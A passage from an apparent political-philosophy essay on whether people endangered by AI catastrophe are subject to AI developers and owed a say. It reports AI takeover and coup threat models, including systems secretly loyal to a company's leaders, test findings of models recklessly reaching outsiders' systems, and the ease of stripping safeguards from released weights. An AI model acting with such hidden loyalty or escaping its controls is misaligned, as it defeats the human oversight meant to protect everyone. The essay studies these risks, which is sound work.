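Developers make decisions that affect this risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Amodei says that Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked potential attempts to use them for bioweapons. Yet *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with its contractors. People exposed to the risk could ask a company to answer for such a lapse, even though it caused no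 pandemic.

### Large cyberattacks

In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took about ten days.

Most damage from cyberattacks is expensive but repairable. Firms restore their systems from backups, and banks can reverse false transactions. But nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and a long power cut in winter could kill a lot of people. Households can protect themselves a little by keeping cash and bottled water, but a patient on a ventilator can't do much about an attack on the hospital's software.

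AI could make such attacks cheaper and more frequent, and the break-ins during tests suggest that some could happen by accident. But the damage from a large cyberattack would usually be reversible, and people's chances of escaping it would vary widely. An attack could come closer to being inescapable and irreversible if it set off something worse, for example by disabling the systems that warn of a nuclear attack.

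### Seizure of power by a small group

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule collapsed within days once the army stopped defending it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They also worry that a company's leaders could build AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, and that other institutions would adopt these systems without knowing about that loyalty.

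If a group seized one country this way, some people could emigrate and other states might help to restore its government. If it seized the whole world, nobody would have anywhere to go. Whether it could keep power permanently is more speculative. The members might quarrel, or their AI systems might fail, and dictators' plans to rule for generations have usually failed. But if the regime didn't need anyone's cooperation, the usual ways of bringing it down would no longer work.

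This outcome traces to a decision more clearly than the others, because seizing power is deliberate. The exposure argument is also less necessary here, since once a group controls the world and issues orders, people are subject to it on every theory of subjection. The argument would matter only beforehand, when a group could take over but hadn't done so. Such a group would have unused power, like Pettit's indulgent master, but a company that might acquire that power in five years doesn't have it yet.

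The table separates the milder and more extreme versions of these outcomes.

| Outcome | Could people escape? | Could survivors repair it? | Could they trace it to a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, lasting loss of control | No, if it is worldwide | No, by definition | Yes, if an identifiable developer's system caused it |
| Gradual, lasting loss of control | Hardly anyone | No, by definition | Not to any one decision |
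| Pandemic like Covid-19 | Some people | Largely, apart from the deaths | To an attacker, and partly to developers |
| Pandemic that kills nearly everyone | Hardly anyone | No | To an attacker, and partly to developers |
| Large cyberattack | Some people | Mostly | To an attacker, and partly to developers |
| Seizure of one country | Some people | Often | Yes |
| Permanent seizure of the world | No | No, by definition | Yes |

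Two outcomes would meet all the conditions, if they are possible: a sudden, lasting and worldwide loss of control that began with an identifiable developer's system, and a permanent seizure of power over the whole world. A pandemic that killed nearly everyone would also meet them, though an AI company would share control of that danger with attackers, DNA suppliers and governments. This is a problem for the exposure argument because the outcomes that fit it best are the most extreme and have the least evidence about them.

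### Releasing a model's weights

In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model with researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, and Meta couldn't get the copies back. Other companies publish their models' weights deliberately, so that anyone can download, run and modify them.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in a way that most decisions about AI are not. When Anthropic learned that its bioweapon filters had been off, it could turn them on again because the model ran on computers it controlled. If a developer discovers that a model it has published can help people make weapons, it can only ask people to delete their copies. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further and remove most of its safeguards at modest cost.

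An irreversible release does not necessarily do irreversible harm. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for about nine months because it feared misuse, and then published it. Nobody can recall the model now, but there is little reason to. Publication becomes dangerous when a model is very capable and nobody yet knows what people could do with it. Waiting then has option value, because a company that keeps a model private this year can still publish it next year.

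Keeping models private is also risky, because a small group could seize power more easily if only three or four companies had the most capable systems. Releasing models openly gives more people access to those capabilities, but it also lets more people misuse them. Someone who fears a coup more than a pandemic could therefore reasonably want companies to release their models.

Publication also ends most of the developer's control. The developer decides whether everyone will have to live with the model's availability, but once the model is published, thousands of strangers decide what to do with their copies. If people are subject to the developer's decision at all, they are most subject to it just before the developer makes it, as with Bureaucracia's canal.

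### How much one developer controls

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

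The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled what would happen if Anthropic stopped training its next model for six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research would continue. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. If this is right, a leading AI company can hardly affect when the danger arrives by stopping its own training for that long.

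But the size of the danger can change even if its timing barely does. Six weeks of better security could prevent somebody from stealing the model, even if equally capable systems appeared elsewhere almost as soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. On his view, the right choices could make the risks very small. This is reassuring, but it also implies that a few developers control a danger to everyone.

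How much one company can reduce the risk depends on what its rivals would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies are building powerful AI and each independently has a 2% chance of causing a worldwide loss of control this decade. The total risk is about 9.6%. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 7.8%. That company controlled about a fifth of the risk, or 1.8 percentage points for everyone alive, which is far more than any driver controls of a pedestrian's risk. Suppose instead that a rival would build the same system two months later, just as carelessly. Stopping would then delay the danger without reducing it, and the company's range of control would be close to zero.

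AI companies often say that if they don't build a dangerous system, someone else will. That doesn't excuse them, just as a soldier in a firing squad isn't excused because the others would shoot anyway. But the exposure argument depends on control as well as blame, and the squad's commander, rather than any single soldier, controls whether the prisoner lives.

No one commands the AI companies in this way, and five companies racing one another can hardly decide to stop as a single agent could. Governments have more control. Lifland estimates that legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If the company kept to it throughout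 the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

Even the American government might not have enough control over the risk to make it very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development and, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, probably an international agreement too. Amodei seems to expect that a slowdown within the United States could achieve most of that reduction. If Lifland is right, the Chinese and American governments together have much more control over the danger than either has alone.

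Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies shouldn't set the pace of AI development. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that regulation shapes which uses of a technology make money. On this view, the race results partly from the decisions of governments, which could change the incentives. That makes it easier to say who controls the danger, but for people in the United States, those in control now include a government that already rules them. People elsewhere face the same danger but can't vote for that government.

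### Estimates and sceptics

Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, asking different respondents different versions of their question.

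| When | Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause this? | 10% |

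All of these answers predate the models of 2025 and 2026. Even the lowest, 0.38%, is high by the standards of risk regulation. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is above all the usual cutoffs. This is the risk from AI as a whole, though, and no single decision controls all of it.

The last two rows are a reason not to take the numbers too literally. An inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the answer to the narrower question should be no higher than the answer to the broader one, but it was twice as high.

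In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to such figures on principle. They point out that the chance of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials, while a poll about unprecedented technology only collects personal judgments. They take long-term risks seriously, but think that putting numbers on them draws attention away from present harms and lets companies appear responsible without answering for what they do now. They also think forecasters favour dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes, and that far less attention goes to the possibility that human rights violations could weaken democracies until they were unable to deal with any catastrophe.

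Much of their criticism is aimed at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. They object that this view lets a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by endless future generations, outweigh any concern for people alive now. The exposure argument doesn't depend on this multiplication, because it is about the prospects of each living person. But it requires the chance of catastrophe to be "sufficient", so their doubts about the numbers still apply.

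They also object to treating advanced AI as inevitable. This objection helps the exposure argument, which works only if people are making decisions that could go another way. If nobody could prevent or shape superintelligent AI, it would be more like the asteroid than the reactor, and nobody would be subject to anyone because of it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to think the most extreme outcomes are unlikely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and institutions adapted slowly. A model may do well on tests long before hospitals or armies rely on it. They distinguish capability from power, and argue that organisations can keep control of capable systems with ordinary methods such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They also think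 a system with dangerous tendencies would probably show them in less important work before anyone trusted it with something critical.

The events of 2026 only partly fit this argument. Testers found reckless behaviour in systems that weren't running anything critical, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the ordinary methods had failed, since a misconfiguration let the models reach outsiders' systems and one case went unnoticed for months. Amodei's account of AI surpassing human abilities in one field after another also makes it riskier to count on decades of adjustment, though capability and adoption can still advance at different speeds.

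Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Their approach would change some answers in the table of outcomes. Faster vaccine production would let more people escape a pandemic, and better backups would make cyberattacks easier to repair, whatever the AI companies decided. An equivalent is harder to think of for a worldwide loss of control, which would have to be stopped before it became lasting.

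## Whether the distinction between affected and subject collapses

If AI systems permanently escaped human control everywhere, a herder in Mongolia would suffer as much as the engineers in California who built them. This may seem to erase the difference between being affected by the engineers' decision and being subject to it. That could mean that the same people are affected and subject, that being affected and being subject give people equally strong claims to a say, or that being subject is just being affected very badly.

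### The same people

Suppose every government signs a treaty that bans the training of AI models above a certain size, and courts everywhere enforce it. The treaty binds everyone on Earth. If the danger is as great as the governments fear, everyone's survival also depends on the treaty, so everyone is both subject to it and affected by it.

But even if the treaty affects exactly the people who are subject to it, being affected and being subject remain distinct, because they have separate causes. If the treaty exempted Iceland, Icelanders would not be subject to it, but it would affect their survival just as much. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the treaty would still bind everyone, but it would hardly affect most people.

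When a company risks everyone's lives without giving any orders, its decision clearly affects everyone, but it is harder to show that everyone is also subject to it. The reactor example suggested that exposure to a risk doesn't make people subject to the owner unless they also have a reason to adapt their lives to the owner's wishes. A company could gain that kind of power over everyone, but not just because its product might cause an accident.

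Where the two groups match, people can agree about who should have a say without settling the boundary problem, because both principles include everyone. But the agreement covers only that decision. The company also decides whom to hire and what to charge, and on most versions of either principle the herder has no claim to a say in those decisions.

### Equally strong claims

The herder isn't subject to Californian law, but she stands to lose as much as any Californian if AI kills everyone. If the strength of a claim depends on what a person stands to lose, her claim is as strong as theirs, whether or not anyone rules her.

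Fung and Gray describe two ways of basing influence on stakes. One gives an equal vote to everyone whose stakes exceed a threshold. The other gives people more influence the more they have at stake, which has odd results if taken literally. Suppose a decision has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. A 20-year-old who would otherwise live another 60 years loses 0.6 years of expected life. An 80-year-old who would otherwise live another eight years loses 0.08 years, or about a month. If votes were proportional to these losses, the 20-year-old would have 7.5 times as many as the 80-year-old.

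Warren wants people with more at stake in a decision to have more influence over it, but he rejects unequal votes. One reason is that taxpayers might stop supporting schools and hospitals they don't use if they had to give up political power to the people who do. He would give everyone the same rights and expect people to use them most when they have the most at stake. Every Canadian has the same right to medical treatment, for example, but sick people use it more. Any parent can join a school's parent-teacher association, but those with a complaint are the most likely to turn up.

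This works much less well for a danger that everyone shares. Warren admits that people with more money, education and standing get more out of such rights, and that it is hard to organise people around long-term benefits that are spread widely. The benefit of preventing human extinction is spread about as widely as possible, so nobody has much more reason to organise than anyone else, and the herder has far fewer means of doing so than a company with lobbyists.

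A threshold therefore suits worldwide dangers better. If everyone faces the same danger, everyone is on the same side of the line, which avoids the usual complaint that someone just below it gets no vote while an almost identical person just above it gets a full one. Somebody still has to decide how large a risk must be before it counts, but that decision doesn't separate people. For dangers that fall unevenly, such as a flood or the loss of jobs in one industry, Warren's approach seems fairer.

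So being affected can give people a claim as strong as a subject's, at least when their lives are at stake. This is the easiest version of the collapse to defend, but it makes the exposure argument largely unnecessary, because if the herder's claim is already as strong as a citizen's, nobody needs to prove that she is subject to anything. A strong claim also doesn't have to be a claim to a vote, as the case of the criminal defendant showed.

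### Subjection as a way of being affected

In 2024 Goodin and Arrhenius proposed treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle. They had already suggested this in a working paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022), after trying to work out who exactly is subject to a law.

One of their examples is Sweden's law that drivers must wear seat belts. If the law binds only people who drive in Sweden, Swedes who never drive aren't subject to it, so under the all-subjected principle they shouldn't vote on it. If it requires everyone in the world to wear a seat belt whenever they drive in Sweden, everyone should vote on it. The reading closest to current practice is a compromise, in which the law applies to everyone in Sweden, whether or not they drive, and to nobody elsewhere. But anyone who chooses this reading because it produces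 the existing electorate is assuming that the existing electorate is the right one, which is what they set out to prove.

The compromise also gives some people a vote for the wrong reason. Suppose Bavaria passes a law on how to make sausages. Bavarians who eat sausages should surely have a vote on it, and the compromise gives them one because they might make sausages one day. But the obvious reason to give them a vote is that a bad sausage might poison them.

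Miller suggested that outsiders may be entitled to a vote if a significant portion of a state's laws apply to them. Goodin and Arrhenius reply that counting laws is meaningless, because a parliament can put the same rules into one long act or fifty short ones. A few laws with heavy penalties may also matter more to someone than hundreds of others. Counting only the laws that make a real difference to a person's life would mean measuring how much the laws affect that person.

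The last difficulty Goodin and Arrhenius raise comes closest to the exposure argument. A government can go to war, leave a treaty or close its borders without passing a law. People should presumably have democratic control over these decisions too, and in ordinary English they are subject to them. But "subject to" here has another of its dictionary meanings, "exposed to something harmful". Goodin and Arrhenius think this is more like being affected by a decision than bound by a law.

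"Subject to" can mean either exposed to something or governed by it. People in Tokyo are subject to earthquakes, but earthquakes don't govern them. Moving straight from "everyone is subject to this risk" to "everyone is subject to whoever created it" therefore changes the meaning of the word. The exposure argument includes premises to justify this step, but its conclusion may still sound more plausible than it is because English uses the same word for both meanings.

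Even if Goodin and Arrhenius are right, being severely affected by a decision doesn't make someone subject to it. Being bound by a law may be one way of being affected, but the farmer ruined by another country's grain policy isn't bound by that policy, however much he loses. If anything, their proposal suggests that badly affected people can deserve a say without being subject to anyone.

Defenders of the all-subjected principle can partly answer Goodin and Arrhenius, who mostly test the principle by comparing who would vote under it with who votes now. Goodin and Arrhenius say that defenders chose this test by claiming that their principle was more realistic than its rival. But the comparison is a weaker objection to someone willing to change who votes, and the exposure argument already calls for a large change. This reply doesn't resolve the case of the sausage-eaters, who would still have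 a vote for the wrong reason.

### Whether any principle could settle it

Valentini thinks neither principle can settle who should decide. In one of her examples, Marc chooses which charity gets his money because the money is his. A university might let a whole department choose a new colleague or leave it to a committee, depending partly on how well the department gets along. One of the principles may happen to fit a particular case, but the purpose of the activity and what works in practice justify the arrangement.

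She takes the same view of democracy, seeing it as a set of institutions that people can justify by appeal to values such as equality, stability and basic rights. These institutions may fail in a country whose people don't trust each other. She also doubts that giving people a vote is enough to make a decision binding on them. Suppose a neighbourhood holds a referendum on an expensive scheme to make its streets prettier, and one resident doesn't care and doesn't vote. If the scheme passes, it seems wrong to say that he must help pay for it because he had the chance to vote.

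If Valentini is right, it matters much less whether the distinction collapses. Proving that everyone was subject to a decision about AI would not settle which arrangement would protect people's lives, treat them as equals and work in practice.

The test of what works needs care, however, because powerful people influence what is possible. Including everyone affected may be impossible in an American election, as Valentini says, but an AI company that has never set up a way to hear from people abroad can't use the lack of one as an excuse.

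### Sulphur, viruses and carbon dioxide

The exposure argument would be too broad if it implied that everyone who makes dangerous decisions rules the world. *Termination Shock*, a novel about a billionaire with a sulphur gun, is a test case. In Fung and Gray's retelling, Texas is too libertarian to stop him and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Other countries send spies, and one sends soldiers for "climate peacekeeping".

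At first the billionaire is just a large-scale polluter. Sulphur falls out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so people could undo most of the cooling by stopping him. But if he kept firing for thirty years while greenhouse gases built up, and then stopped, the warming he had been preventing would arrive within a decade or two. This is the "termination shock" of the title. Every government would have a reason to keep him happy, and he could ask for a great deal in return. He would be ruling people to some extent, because they depended on him. An AI company could gain similar power over people if hospitals and power grids everywhere came to depend on its systems, even if those systems never caused an accident.

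It also matters whom people have a claim against. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) would give a say to everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to make. The United States could stop the billionaire, so on this view foreigners could demand a say from its government. But that government can also make many other decisions that foreseeably affect almost everyone, so limiting the principle in this way may not keep its electorate small.

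Research on dangerous viruses is a better test of whether the argument applies too widely. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby later estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier thought the risk was far smaller.

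Suppose Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, and the pandemic would kill 20 million of the world's eight billion people. One laboratory would then give each person between a 1 in 4,000,000 and a 1 in 400,000 chance of dying every year. The stricter of the cutoffs that risk regulators usually propose lies within this range. But even a higher risk wouldn't make Fouchier a ruler, because nobody had a reason to obey or flatter him. The American government had more lasting control, and it stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017. People abroad could reasonably have wanted a say in that policy. Hardly anyone would want a worldwide vote on each experiment, and neither principle requires one. As Goodin says in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the principles concern who should vote on a matter, not which matters should be put to a vote.

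It is harder to say whether large emitters of carbon dioxide subject people in other countries to their decisions or only affect them. China produces roughly a third of the world's emissions, and much of the warming will last for centuries. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 11,000 people, lies a few metres above the sea. Australia has agreed to let 280 Tuvaluans a year move there, a rate at which everyone could leave in about forty years. Moving would protect them from the flooding, but they would still lose their country. Yet no single government controls whether Tuvalu floods, because the seas would keep rising even if China stopped all its emissions tomorrow.

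Warren thinks that when nobody is responsible for an effect on people's essential interests, people should create a body that is, and he counts the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction. On his view, Tuvaluans can demand a share in an institution that doesn't fully exist yet. This describes the problem more naturally than saying that China's power stations make it Tuvalu's ruler, which would be a stretch. People endangered by a race between AI companies that no single company can stop could arguably make the same demand as the Tuvaluans.

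### The losses from not building AI

Halting AI could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that AI much more capable than humans could develop medicine to prevent many of these deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise soon die, and thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading.

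His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase their life expectancy if

**(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds as long as the chance is below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on how much the medicine could do and on who is asking. The last two people in the table are invented.

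| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Launching adds years if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Average person, modest medicine | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 80-year-old, modest medicine | 8 | 28 | 71% |
| 20-year-old, modest medicine | 60 | 80 | 25% |

Bostrom notes this conflict himself. Other things being equal, old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people do. His more detailed models account for safety research, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly to a capable system and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

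The models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* consider only people alive today, and Bostrom acknowledges in the preface to the online version that choosing the best timing overall would require weighing other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

The exposure argument faces a problem even if Bostrom's numbers are far too optimistic. An 80-year-old with a failing heart can't escape her illness, and nobody can undo her death. If a government halts AI and this deprives her of a cure, she seems to meet the same conditions as the people a launch would endanger. Everyone would then be subject to whoever decides about superintelligence, whatever they decide.

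Defenders can accept some of this, because their argument concerns who should decide and doesn't imply that the decision should be to stop. If launching and halting both determine whether people live, perhaps both decisions belong to everyone. But the same reasoning applies to almost any large decision. It would imply that a drug company that abandoned a malaria vaccine rules everyone the vaccine might have saved. The World Health Organization led the campaign that had wiped out smallpox by 1980. This unavoidably changed the life prospects of everyone born since, but hardly anyone thinks that the organization rules them.

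The defender could reply that failing to help people is different from endangering them. This is plausible when a company simply decides not to build something. The patient is then no worse off than if the company had never existed, so she has no more right to vote on its decision than the refugee had to vote on the woman's choice of husband.

A government that forbids everyone to build superintelligence is like a man who stops a lifeguard from reaching a drowning swimmer. He might have a good reason, for instance if the lifeguard's boat would probably run over other swimmers, but he can't say that he merely stood by. A ban is also a law, so AI companies are subject to it on any theory. The patient's position is different if the law requires nothing of her, even though she may die because of it.

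A ban is also usually easier for humanity to reverse than a launch. A government can lift a ban, but nobody could undo a launch that had killed everyone. Bostrom warns, though, that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or that enforcing a ban could push the world towards totalitarianism. Lifting a ban also can't help a patient who died while it was in force, so a ban can be as final as a launch for some of the people living under it.

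A global choice therefore does not always subject everyone to it. The most plausible cases of subjection involve a lasting power to make people worse off than they would otherwise be, or to stop others from helping them. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could involve such a power, so people who might lose from a ban have as good a reason to want a say as those who might lose from a launch.

### Vetoes, votes and consultations

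None of the three meanings of collapse supports giving each person a veto. If everyone could block either a launch or a ban, one frightened person could stop the launch and one dying patient could stop the ban. The outcome would then default to whatever counted as doing nothing. Vetoes also make agreement nearly impossible in large groups. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be about 1 in 3,000.

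| What "collapse" means | Form of say it best supports | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same people are affected and subject | An equal vote on that decision, probably through representatives | No worldwide body exists to hold the vote |
| Both have equally strong claims | Representation or consultation, with more attention to those with more at stake | Well-organised groups get most of the attention |
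| Subjection is a high degree of being affected | An equal vote above some threshold, and a lesser say below it | Somebody has to set the threshold |

Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, gives reasons to doubt that a worldwide vote would be democratic even if someone could organise it. She argues that political equality requires free speech and a real opportunity to influence the result, as well as a ballot. It also depends on people caring enough about each other to listen and compromise. She thinks states are the best available means of securing these conditions, and rejects a single worldwide electorate. A worldwide vote on AI would include many people who can't safely criticise their own governments, let alone a foreign company. This is a good reason not to rely on a vote alone, but it doesn't show that people without a vote should have no say.

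On another view, which Fung and Gray associate with Anna Stilz, some people who seem to be wrongly denied a vote are really having their basic rights violated. People exposed to a decision might therefore be owed protection but not a vote.

The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. As quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". This would let the public as a whole block development, though no individual could. But the Statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure its support. It also requires public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. If a ban could lead to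 some people's deaths, this difference is hard to defend by appealing to who is entitled to a say. A better defence is that a ban is usually easier to reverse than a launch.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a procedure for consulting the whole world, starting with the chatbots that about a billion people already use every month. Within months, AI companies could ask their users what they want the technology to do and what it should never do, and draft a set of principles. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, citizens' assemblies around the world, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

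Some evidence suggests that the early stages could work. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model, and the resulting model gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one. Meta has run online discussions about harassment in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. These exercises show that companies can collect opinions from large groups, but not that they will act on those opinions when doing so is expensive. Landemore also warns that AI models are not neutral summarisers, citing a comparison in which some models' values were more secular or individualist than those of any of the 88 countries surveyed.

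Her proposal has the opposite weakness to the Statement's. It explains how to find out what people think, but the result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and activists can cite when somebody violates it. That may be enough for people who are merely affected by decisions about AI, but not for people who are subject to them, since a country is not democratic if its government can ignore every election.

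If the proposal works, it could still weaken the excuse that including everyone is impossible, which matters a great deal on Valentini's view. But its first stage would reach only people who use chatbots. The herder in Mongolia may never have used one, so she would have to wait for the assemblies, even though an AI catastrophe would endanger her as much as anyone.
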